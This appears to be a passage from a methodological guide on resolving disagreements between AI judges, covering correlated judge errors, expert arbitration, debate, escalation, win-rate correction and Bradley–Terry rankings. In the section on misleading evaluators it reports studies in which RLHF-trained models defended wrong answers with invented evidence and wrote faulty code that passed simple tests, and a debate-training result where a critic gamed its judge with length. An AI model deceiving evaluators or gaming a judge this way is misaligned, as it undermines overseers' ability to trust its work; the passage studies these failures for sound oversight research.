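The bag problem has only one reading because it says that the first ball stays out. If it said only "two balls are drawn, one after the other", a judge could defend 9/25, and more votes wouldn't show which reading the author meant. *Theoria* (2026) tested a system that certifies answers to questions from the verified part of Humanity's Last Exam. Of 105 certified answers, 96 matched the answer key. The other nine differed from it in convention, interpretation or how the answer was extracted, and a charitable review found all nine defensible. Ambiguity might therefore account for as many as nine mismatches, but a stricter reviewer might have accepted fewer of the answers. Zhai and colleagues look for ambiguity in questions that several strong models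 all fail. Experts may re-examine these questions for missing information or unstated conventions.

Judges sometimes disagree because they apply different standards, as happened in a study of the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essays using the same official rules. All 29 graders gave similar scores on ten essays, for which the rules covered everything that mattered. The disagreement came from one question, where some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The rules don't specify how serious that omission is. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2.

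None of the 26 models reproduced the third examiner's reading, and 22 scored in or near the majority's range. An evaluator who polled only models would have seen near-consensus and missed a qualified examiner's reading. The examiners could settle the dispute by adding a rule about missing citations, whereas a vote would settle it only for this essay.

When judges apply different standards, one is usually stricter across many cases, whereas occasional mistakes make a judge too strict on some cases and too lenient on others. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had three models look for solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. GPT-5.2 had interpreted rules meant to narrow the definition as allowing it to flag more. Rewording those rules would probably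 help more than overruling GPT-5.2 by majority vote on each solution.

Slips are the easiest disagreements to settle. If one judge picks 9/25, the evaluator can ask both judges for the chance that the second ball is red if the first was red. One will answer 2/4 and the other 3/5, and counting the remaining balls shows which is right. Asking for a specific value like this works better than asking each judge what it thinks of the other's verdict, which invites it to defend its own.

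A question that is too difficult for all the judges is harder to recognise, because they may all miss the same flaw and agree, which leaves no disagreement to investigate. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* reports that judges tend to miss shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

### Why a majority is weaker than it looks

Evaluators often deal with disagreement by asking several models and taking the majority verdict. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time, but language models' errors are not independent.

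To measure the overlap, write 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one, and calculate the correlation *ρ* between two judges' records. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. Suppose *k* judges have the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of their average error is then

σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*,

where σ² is the variance for one judge. For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. The two are equal when

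*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

which is the effective number of judges. Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.39 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 9/4.12 = 2.2 independent ones. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 10/2.89 = 3.5. However many judges the evaluator adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 2.6 when *ρ* is 0.39.

Correlated errors make a panel's verdict less reliable. Suppose, in a simple model, that three judges, each right 90% of the time, act as a single judge on 39% of pairs and vote independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.39. The majority is then right 94.4% of the time, compared with 97.2% if the judges were fully independent. The effect on unanimous verdicts is larger, with about 4.7% of them wrong instead of 0.1%.

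The two correlations come from two studies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had five small open models, each with two different prompts, and another panel had three leading models from different companies.

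| Panel | Items | Mean error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges | 1,000 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ten open-model judges | 1,133 | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 400 | 0.56 | 1.41 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On 29 of those items, they all chose the same wrong label. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, including these 29, so 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

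Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since people often disagreed about the labels too. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, which have definite answers, they were equivalent to 1.99. The majority was right on 92.7% of those pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. An evaluator needs some pairs with known answers to identify the best judge, but collecting those pairs may help more than adding eight judges.

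Judges from different companies still tended to make errors together, which limits the benefit of combining them. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

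Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the effective number, which measures the judges' independence but not their accuracy, rose to 3.83. Yet the majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models were much less accurate.

More sophisticated ways of counting votes recover little of the lost information. Kohli compared the panel's accuracy with what independent judges of the same quality would achieve, and the best stable method of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly lowered the effective number of independent judges, to 1.94. Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a difference between two systems look significant when it isn't, which happened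 in up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons.

Repeated votes from one model are worth even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 among repeated votes from one MiniMax model and 0.94 to 0.97 among those from one Qwen3 model. By the formula, nine MiniMax votes are worth about 1.4 independent votes, and nine Qwen3 votes about 1.05. Repeated votes can show how stable a model's verdict is, but they add little independent judgment.

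Even a panel of the best available judges may be barely more accurate than the best single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge panels drawn from its five best small models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time.

### People as arbiters

When models can't settle a question, evaluators turn to experts, who agree more often on whether an answer is correct than on whether the reasoning is sound. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians graded model responses to the same 43 research-level questions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the response contained incorrect logic. They gave the same grade for overall progress, on a four-point scale, 56.2% of the time. Expert arbiters are therefore most reliable when asked which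 final answer is right.

Experts can also disagree about whether a claim can be checked at all. In *HERA* (2026), which assesses an AI agent that measures quantum devices, two experts reviewed 212 items. One called 51 unverifiable and the other called 24 unverifiable, but they agreed on only eight of these. On the 145 items that both graded, they gave the same grade 64.8% of the time, below the 70% the researchers had predicted.

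Research mathematics is even harder to judge. First Proof tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. In its second batch, two or three mathematicians refereed each of 39 solutions from four AI systems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later built a test set from three of these systems' solutions, keeping only the 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Each system had attempted ten problems, so the three had produced 29 or 30 proofs, and the referees must have disagreed on 13 or 14 of them. By comparison, the contest experts who worked with Dekoninck and colleagues marked fewer than 3% of their judgements as uncertain.

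When judges disagree, evaluators can bring in another judge or report the result as inconclusive. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, gave problems to two experts where possible and brought in a third if they disagreed. *RMA* (2026) used at least three experts for each First Proof problem and hid which system had written each solution. For the first batch, it reported "inconclusive" unless all the experts agreed. A third expert produces a verdict on every problem, but requiring unanimity is safer when a wrong verdict would be worse than none.

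Expert time is also scarce, and reading a wrong proof can take hours. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the third First Proof batch, released in October 2026, used thirty expert reviewers and allowed negative scores for incorrect solutions. A blank submission or a result labeled as partial scored zero for correctness, so a system could score lower by presenting a wrong proof as complete than by indicating that it had no full solution.

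#### When wrong answers persuade people

People who lack expertise or time can be poor arbiters, particularly if a model has learned to win their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two small models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for responses that people are likely to approve. Evaluators judged the models' work before and after this training, with three minutes for an answer about a long passage or ten minutes for a program.

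The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. In one version of the reading task, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. When they judged programs, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests evaluators tried.

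Those models are now old and the evaluators were in a hurry, but newer work suggests the problem remains. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, facts and logic. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

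When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and people apparently learned nothing about which adviser to trust. Arguing for the truth gave an adviser an advantage only when people were already very confident of their answer.

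Arbiters usually get no feedback, because nobody knows the answer to the disputed question. Evaluators can provide some by mixing in problems with known answers and telling arbiters how they did on them. It also makes sense for arbiters to solve the problem before they read either response, as a model judge should.

### Debate

In a debate, two models each argue for one of the answers, and a judge reads both sides before deciding. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. In the bag problem, the model arguing for 3/10 would point out that only two of the four remaining balls are red, which the judge could check without solving the whole problem.

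*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best early results for debate. Two models debated questions about a story that the judge could not read, and they could support their claims with quotations that a program verified. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges. When judges instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy was 78% for humans and 54% for models.

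Much of that gain may have come from the quotations, which gave the judge evidence it otherwise lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including some in mathematics and logic where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate always beat a single adviser assigned a side at random. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Someone comparing two responses to a mathematics problem can usually see all the relevant information too.

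*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate protected judges better than a single adviser did. When the single adviser argued for the wrong side, the accuracy of two model judges on claims about Covid and the climate fell sharply. Debate was also the most successful of four oversight games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025), but it succeeded only 51.7% of the time when the supervised system was 400 Elo points stronger than its supervisor, and less often when the gap was larger.

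#### Results from 2026

In the largest recent test, debate worked better with human judges than with AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate. The table combines their results with Khan and colleagues'.

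| Judge | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, story hidden (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% |
| Models, story hidden (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 76% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Carro and colleagues) | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Carro and colleagues) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

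The human judges started below 50% partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Debate helped them and a single adviser did not, but their accuracy with debate, 57.6%, is still not far above 50%. The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but Gemma's drop was too large to be explained that way.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, compared with having the judge hear only the proposer. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked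 what the critic said.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and having a critic made the judge less careful. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. In the rest of the verdicts with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pairing, so an evaluator can get most of the benefit from one independent critique.

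Debate may be more useful in training, where a model can learn to exploit a fixed judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level much longer. Training with an answer checker reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer checker. This worked only with a word limit on the critic. Without one, the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments.

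#### Discussion among the judges

Letting the judges talk to one another has mostly failed. In *SLMJury*, every panel that debated its verdict was less accurate than its best member, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Carro and colleagues tried discussion after the debates, and people's accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting without discussion had raised human groups' accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

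When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Some copies had been given true background beliefs and others false ones, which kept the starting figure near 50%. When the copies didn't have to agree, those in the minority still often gave way, and they abandoned right answers more often (25.8% of the time) than wrong ones (17.7%). Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. An evaluator who wants to try discussion should use different models and record their independent verdicts first.

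### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Escalation uses a cheap judge for most pairs and a stronger one when the first is unsure. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with Jev, the fast decision model, and GPT-6. If Jev gives its verdict a probability above a set threshold, the evaluator accepts it; otherwise, GPT-6 decides.

With a threshold fixed in advance, GPT-6 judged only 31% of 1,610 new pairs. The combination cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone. It was also 0.9 points more accurate, even though GPT-6 is the stronger judge, because Jev did better on some easy pairs about chat and safety.

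Pairs with right and wrong answers had to be escalated more often. On JudgeBench, Jev alone was 12 points less accurate than GPT-6, and combining the two closed 94% of that gap by escalating 65% of the pairs to GPT-6. On 570 pairs from two other tests of correctness, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. Li and colleagues recommend setting the escalation threshold cautiously, using about 100 labelled examples from the same task. In their simulations, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

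Escalation can't catch an error that the first judge makes with confidence. Jev's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong response had the more elaborate style. Adding a second inexpensive judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three inexpensive language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. A stronger judge is more promising. On the 69 JudgeBench pairs where Jev and GPT-6 disagreed, human reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

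### An adjudication procedure

An evaluator can settle most disagreements in this order, stopping as soon as one step gives a clear result:

1. **Name the disputed step.** Find the first statement that one judge accepts and the other rejects. If there isn't one, compare how the judges read the problem and the grading rules, then fix the wording or the rule.
2. **Check it with a tool.** Run the code, do the arithmetic, look up the fact or use a proof checker.
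3. **Ask a fresh solver.** Give a capable model the problem, or only the disputed step, without the responses, the verdicts or the vote count. Use a model that neither judged the pair nor wrote either response.
4. **Call an expert.** Hide the authors and the votes, and ask for a solution before showing the responses. For an important case, use two experts working separately and a third if they disagree.
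5. **Record "undecided".** Note the disputed step and the reason nobody could settle it, so that a better judge can return to it later.

For the bag problem, the procedure ends at step 2 because counting the pairs of balls confirms 3/10. The verdict would be A even if four out of five judges had chosen 9/25.

A fresh solver's answer is evidence, but it doesn't settle the case, because the solver may share the judges' blind spot. If the solver agrees with one judge but can't give a checkable justification for the disputed step, the case should go to an expert or stay undecided.

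If every judge makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to trigger this procedure. The evaluator should therefore also put a random sample of unanimous verdicts through steps 2 to 4, giving priority to problems that the judges struggle to solve on their own.

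## Measuring a judge's accuracy and comparing models with its verdicts

To measure a judge's accuracy, an evaluator needs response pairs for which they already know the correct verdict, because a judge can be consistent and confident but still wrong.

### Choosing the test pairs

The test pairs should come from the same tasks and models that the judge will face in use, ideally as a random sample. For models X and Y, the evaluator labels each pair "only X right", "only Y right", "both" or "neither", using an expert's judgment or a reliable answer key. The evaluator then runs the judge exactly as in real use and counts the correct verdicts.

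Suppose the judge is right on 80% of 200 pairs. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points, so its true accuracy is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

A sample of difficult cases helps find a judge's weaknesses but can give a badly wrong estimate of its usual accuracy. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Its F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases) was 0.67 on a sample weighted towards hard cases and 0.92 on a balanced sample.

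The sample also needs pairs in which both answers are wrong, because they are especially hard for judges. Stephan and colleagues let their judges answer "both" or "neither" as well as A or B. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, gave the correct verdict on three sets of mathematics problems, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Problems | All pairs | Same answer | Different answers | Exactly one right |
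|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 90% | 95% | 70% | 78% |
| AQUA-RAT (multiple choice) | 74% | 80% | 57% | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

An evaluator who reported only the 90% for GSM8K would greatly overstate how well this judge settles disagreements. Accuracy was lower on pairs with different answers than on pairs with exactly one right answer, because the answers can also differ when both are wrong. The four best judges recognised over 95% of pairs where both answers were right, but had the most trouble when both were wrong.

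A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model is right. Suppose a sample has 200 discriminative pairs, with X right on 80 and Y right on 120. The judge chooses correctly on 68 of X's 80 pairs (85%) and 84 of Y's 120 (70%), for an overall accuracy of 76%. But it picks X on 104 pairs, 68 correctly and 36 wrongly, so X appears to win 52% of the time although Y is right more often. This could happen if X writes long, confident arguments like Response B's and Y writes bare answers like Response A's.

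Real imbalances can be much larger. In Stephan and colleagues' tests, judges sometimes approached 100% accuracy when the stronger model was right, but often scored below 20% when the weaker one was. An evaluator should therefore report the two accuracies separately. Each will have a wider margin of error than the overall figure. The margin for the 70% measured on 120 pairs is about 8 points.

### Accuracy under different conditions

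*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a judge's accuracy into eight parts. Four measure whether the judge notices a particular kind of error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. Three measure whether it still picks the right response after a change in style, length or order. The eighth measures whether the judge's explanation for a right verdict identifies the actual error.

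To measure all eight, the researchers had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a flawed one to each of 2,092 questions in medicine, law, mathematics and other subjects. A judge passes the tests of style, length and order only if it is right both before and after that feature is changed, because a consistently wrong judge is no more useful than an unstable one.

Most judges scored above 90% in most conditions, so the researchers also built a harder set of 139 pairs. The table shows three of the seven judges. Random guessing would score 50% in the first three columns and 25% in the last.

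| Judge | All pairs | Invented fact | Missing qualification | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 81% | 37% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 27% | 52% | 39% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy of the seven judges, but it usually preferred the answer that left out an important qualification. It was right on 37% of these pairs. Because there were only 30 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 52%. Even so, an evaluator comparing legal answers, where a missing exception can be the whole error, shouldn't choose a judge by its overall accuracy.

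A judge can also reach a right verdict for a wrong reason. A judge that picks Response A because it is shorter is right about the bag problem, but it will be wrong when the shorter answer is wrong. On a different set of 245 hard questions, GPT-4o-mini's explanations supported 75% of its right verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's supported 86%. The 75% figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 25% to 100%. Across all cases, including wrong verdicts, GPT-4o-mini gave a right verdict with a supporting explanation only 20% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude.

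Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed the explanations. It agreed with a human on 92% of a sample of 120, and all its errors came from being too strict.

The best judge on one benchmark may not be the best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the planted errors, but on JudgeBench it was right in both response orders on only 68% of pairs, compared with 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues also used JudgeBench-Pro, whose pairs contain features meant to mislead judges. Gemini's score fell to about 71% on that benchmark, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 66% to about 16%. An evaluator who expects misleading responses should include some when testing a judge.

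### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows how often the judge is right for each model, they can estimate what the win rate would have been without its errors. The calculation applies to discriminative pairs. Let *x* be the share in which X is right, *s* the judge's accuracy when X is right, and *t* its accuracy when Y is right. The judge picks X correctly in *sx* of all pairs and wrongly in (1 − *t*)(1 − *x*), so X's observed win rate is

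*w* = *sx* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *x*).

Rearranging gives

*x* = (*w* + *t* − 1)/(*s* + *t* − 1).

With *s* = 0.85, *t* = 0.70 and *w* = 0.52, this is 0.22/0.55 = 0.40. X wins 52% of the verdicts but is right in only 40% of the pairs, matching the 80 out of 200 in the example. If the two models were equally good, this judge would still give X 57.5% of the wins.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges that mark single responses right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that win rates have the same bias.

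The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because *s* and *t* are themselves estimates. Its standard error is approximately

√[*w*(1 − *w*)/*n* + *x*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *x*)²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₂] / (*s* + *t* − 1),

where *n* is the number of pairs behind the win rate, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of test pairs on which X and Y were right. If the judge compares another 2,000 pairs of the same kind and again picks X 52% of the time, the 80 and 120 test pairs give a corrected share of 40% with a margin of 11 points. That range, 29% to 51%, just includes a tie.

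If the 200 test pairs are a random sample, they give a more precise estimate without the judge. X's share in them is 40%, with a margin of only 7 points. The correction becomes worthwhile when the judge is more accurate. With *s* and *t* both at 0.95, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 4 points for the same numbers of pairs.

A third method, PPI++, takes the result from the labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on all the pairs differ from its verdicts on that sample. In the example, it would reduce the margin from 7 points to about 6. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared these methods on win rates with human labels. The classical correction gave intervals too wide to be useful, while PPI++ gave intervals of moderate width that contained the true value. Without correction, the nominal 95% intervals for some combinations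 of judge and model never contained the true value.

No correction can make a win rate reliable if the judge's verdicts hardly depend on which answer is correct. Qwen 2 72B almost always chose its own answers over Mistral 7B's on MATH, so its *s* + *t* − 1 is only 0.052, and an error of one point in the win rate would move the corrected share by 19 points.

The formula also fails if some pairs have no right answer. Suppose the judge compares 50 such pairs on top of the original 200 and picks X in 35 of them. X now wins 139 of 250, or 55.6%, and the formula would put its true share at 47% instead of 40%. If *n*₀ is the share of pairs with no right answer and *u* is how often the judge picks X on them, the evaluator should first replace the raw win rate *w* with (*w* − *n*₀*u*)/(1 − *n*₀). In this example, the corrected rate is (0.556 − 0.2 × 0.7)/0.8 = 0.52, and the formula again gives 40%.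 The evaluator can estimate *n*₀ and *u* only if the test sample includes pairs with no right answer.

### When the errors change with the model

A correction measured on one model may not work for the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows this with 35 versions of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software. Each version attempted the same 250 issues, and software tests determined whether its fixes worked. Three judges saw each issue and fix, but not the tests, and judged whether the fix worked.

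The judges accepted many failed fixes. For the typical version, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of them, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66%. The rate rose with the agent's ability. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. A later experiment on eight versions of another agent found the same pattern. Better agents' mistakes may look more convincing, but the study doesn't establish the cause. The tests also reject some good fixes, but GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample and found no sign that this explained the pattern.

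Correcting a new version's score with error rates measured on the old version can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose both versions fix 60% of issues, and the judge accepts 80% of working fixes from each. It accepts 50% of the old version's failures but 60% of the new version's. The measured success rates would be 68% and 72%, a false improvement of 4 points. Correcting both figures with the old error rates gives 60% for the old version and (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.80 − 0.50) ≈ 73% for the new one, so the false improvement grows to 13 points.

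This happened when Li compared 20 pairs of versions with each of the three judges. Without correction, the measured difference between versions was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's score with the older one's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate.

The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 to 0.79. But in eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge's verdicts showed a significant improvement that the tests didn't confirm. In one of these, the newer version scored 0.4 points lower than the older one on the tests but 9.6 points higher according to GPT-6 Sol. Some of the eight improvements may be real, since the newer version also scored higher on the tests in six of them.

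A worse error appeared in simulated customer-service conversations for a shop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 9 percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-4o, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o almost 18 points ahead. Shop policy barred agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol often rejected its successful conversations for that reason. The judge's standard may have been reasonable, but it differed from the official score, which checked only whether the task ended correctly.

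Li recommends checking the results of both versions on the same random set of tasks instead of relying on old error rates. The judge's verdicts can supplement this check but save little work; on 80 coding issues, they narrowed the margin of error by about 5%. Detecting a small difference takes a large sample with or without a judge. If two versions differ by 5 percentage points overall and get different results on a quarter of tasks, doing so reliably takes about 778 labelled tasks without a judge, or 613 with a fairly informative one.

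Changing the prompt can also change a judge's errors. Crayton's scorer had a high F1 score overall, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% across six ways of questioning a model. Those rates come from as few as 20 responses and could differ by chance. In a larger test on matched questions, however, one prompt increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 according to the language model that supplied the reference labels.

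### The Bradley–Terry model

To compare many models, evaluators usually combine the verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength score. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the probability that the first wins a comparison is

P = 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Two models of equal strength should each win 50% of their comparisons, and a model with a lead of 1 should win 73%. If X leads Y by 1 and Y leads Z by 1, X leads Z by 2 and should win 88% of their comparisons. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Since all the strengths are on one scale, the evaluator doesn't need to compare every pair directly.

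Elo ratings use the same kind of formula as Bradley–Terry but update after each comparison, so the order of the comparisons affects the result. Remeli and Hardt tried four ways of combining verdicts on five benchmarks, and the Bradley–Terry rankings matched the accuracy rankings best on average.

Evaluators can add terms for features that influence the judge. The equation is easiest to write in log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which in the basic model equal *a* − *b*. A version with the main biases is

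log-odds = *a* − *b* + *p* + (*f*₁ − *f*₂) + *c*(*l*₁ − *l*₂).

Here *p* is the advantage of appearing first, *f*₁ and *f*₂ measure how much the judge favours the model that wrote each response, and *c* is the effect of the difference between the lengths *l*₁ and *l*₂. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends terms like these in place of simple win rates. Remeli and Hardt also count headings, bold text and lists, and record whether the judge belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the response.

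Suppose model X wins 60% of its comparisons with model Y, a log-odds of 0.41. If X's answers are longer and the extra length adds 0.30 to the log-odds, the difference in strength accounts for only 0.11, and X would win about 53% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

With only one judge, *a* and *f*₁ always appear together, so the model can't separate an author's real strength from the judge's preference for it. Using several judges, or assuming that the same preference applies to a whole model family, can help. The effect of length is also hard to separate from strength if one model always writes long answers and another always writes short ones.

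Adding bias terms also makes the results worse when there is no bias to correct. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that the model with bias terms found 79% of the best items, compared with 86% for the ordinary model.

### Do the rankings match accuracy?

Remeli and Hardt tested whether verdicts given without an answer key can rank models by accuracy. They used five benchmarks with known answers and turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, saw two responses and had to pick the one it was more confident was correct. They then compared the Bradley–Terry ranking computed from these verdicts with the ranking by accuracy. They also tried an alternative in which the same judge, still without the answer key, saw one response at a time and marked it right or wrong.

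The table shows the share of model pairs that each method put in the wrong order. The figures for direct marking on the first four benchmarks are calculated from the published correlations.

| Benchmark | Models | Misordered by comparisons | Misordered by direct marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 12 | 6% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 9% | 7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 7% | 5% |
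| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 13 | 8% | 5% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 11 | 20% | 38% |

On the first four benchmarks, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the comparison ranking and the accuracy ranking was above 0.9. Direct marking did slightly better there, so comparisons have no general advantage. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, but it still put 80% of the model pairs in the right order by comparing their responses. When o3, which could answer 59.3%, was the judge, direct marking was more accurate than comparison.

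Comparisons worked better than direct marking for three of the four weak judges on SimpleQA. Microsoft's phi-4 failed at direct marking partly because it marked most refusals to answer as incorrect, and so ranked cautious models too low. Phi-4 misordered an average of about 20% of model pairs across all five benchmarks when it compared responses, and 49% when it marked them directly, which is close to guessing.

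The exception was gemma-3-27b-it, whose direct marks ranked the models better than its comparisons did. It marked 91% of the attempted answers correct, although most were wrong. But it rejected 8% to 22% of answers from the three least accurate models and only 1% to 2% from the three most accurate. A judge can therefore rank models well even when its estimates of their accuracy are badly wrong.

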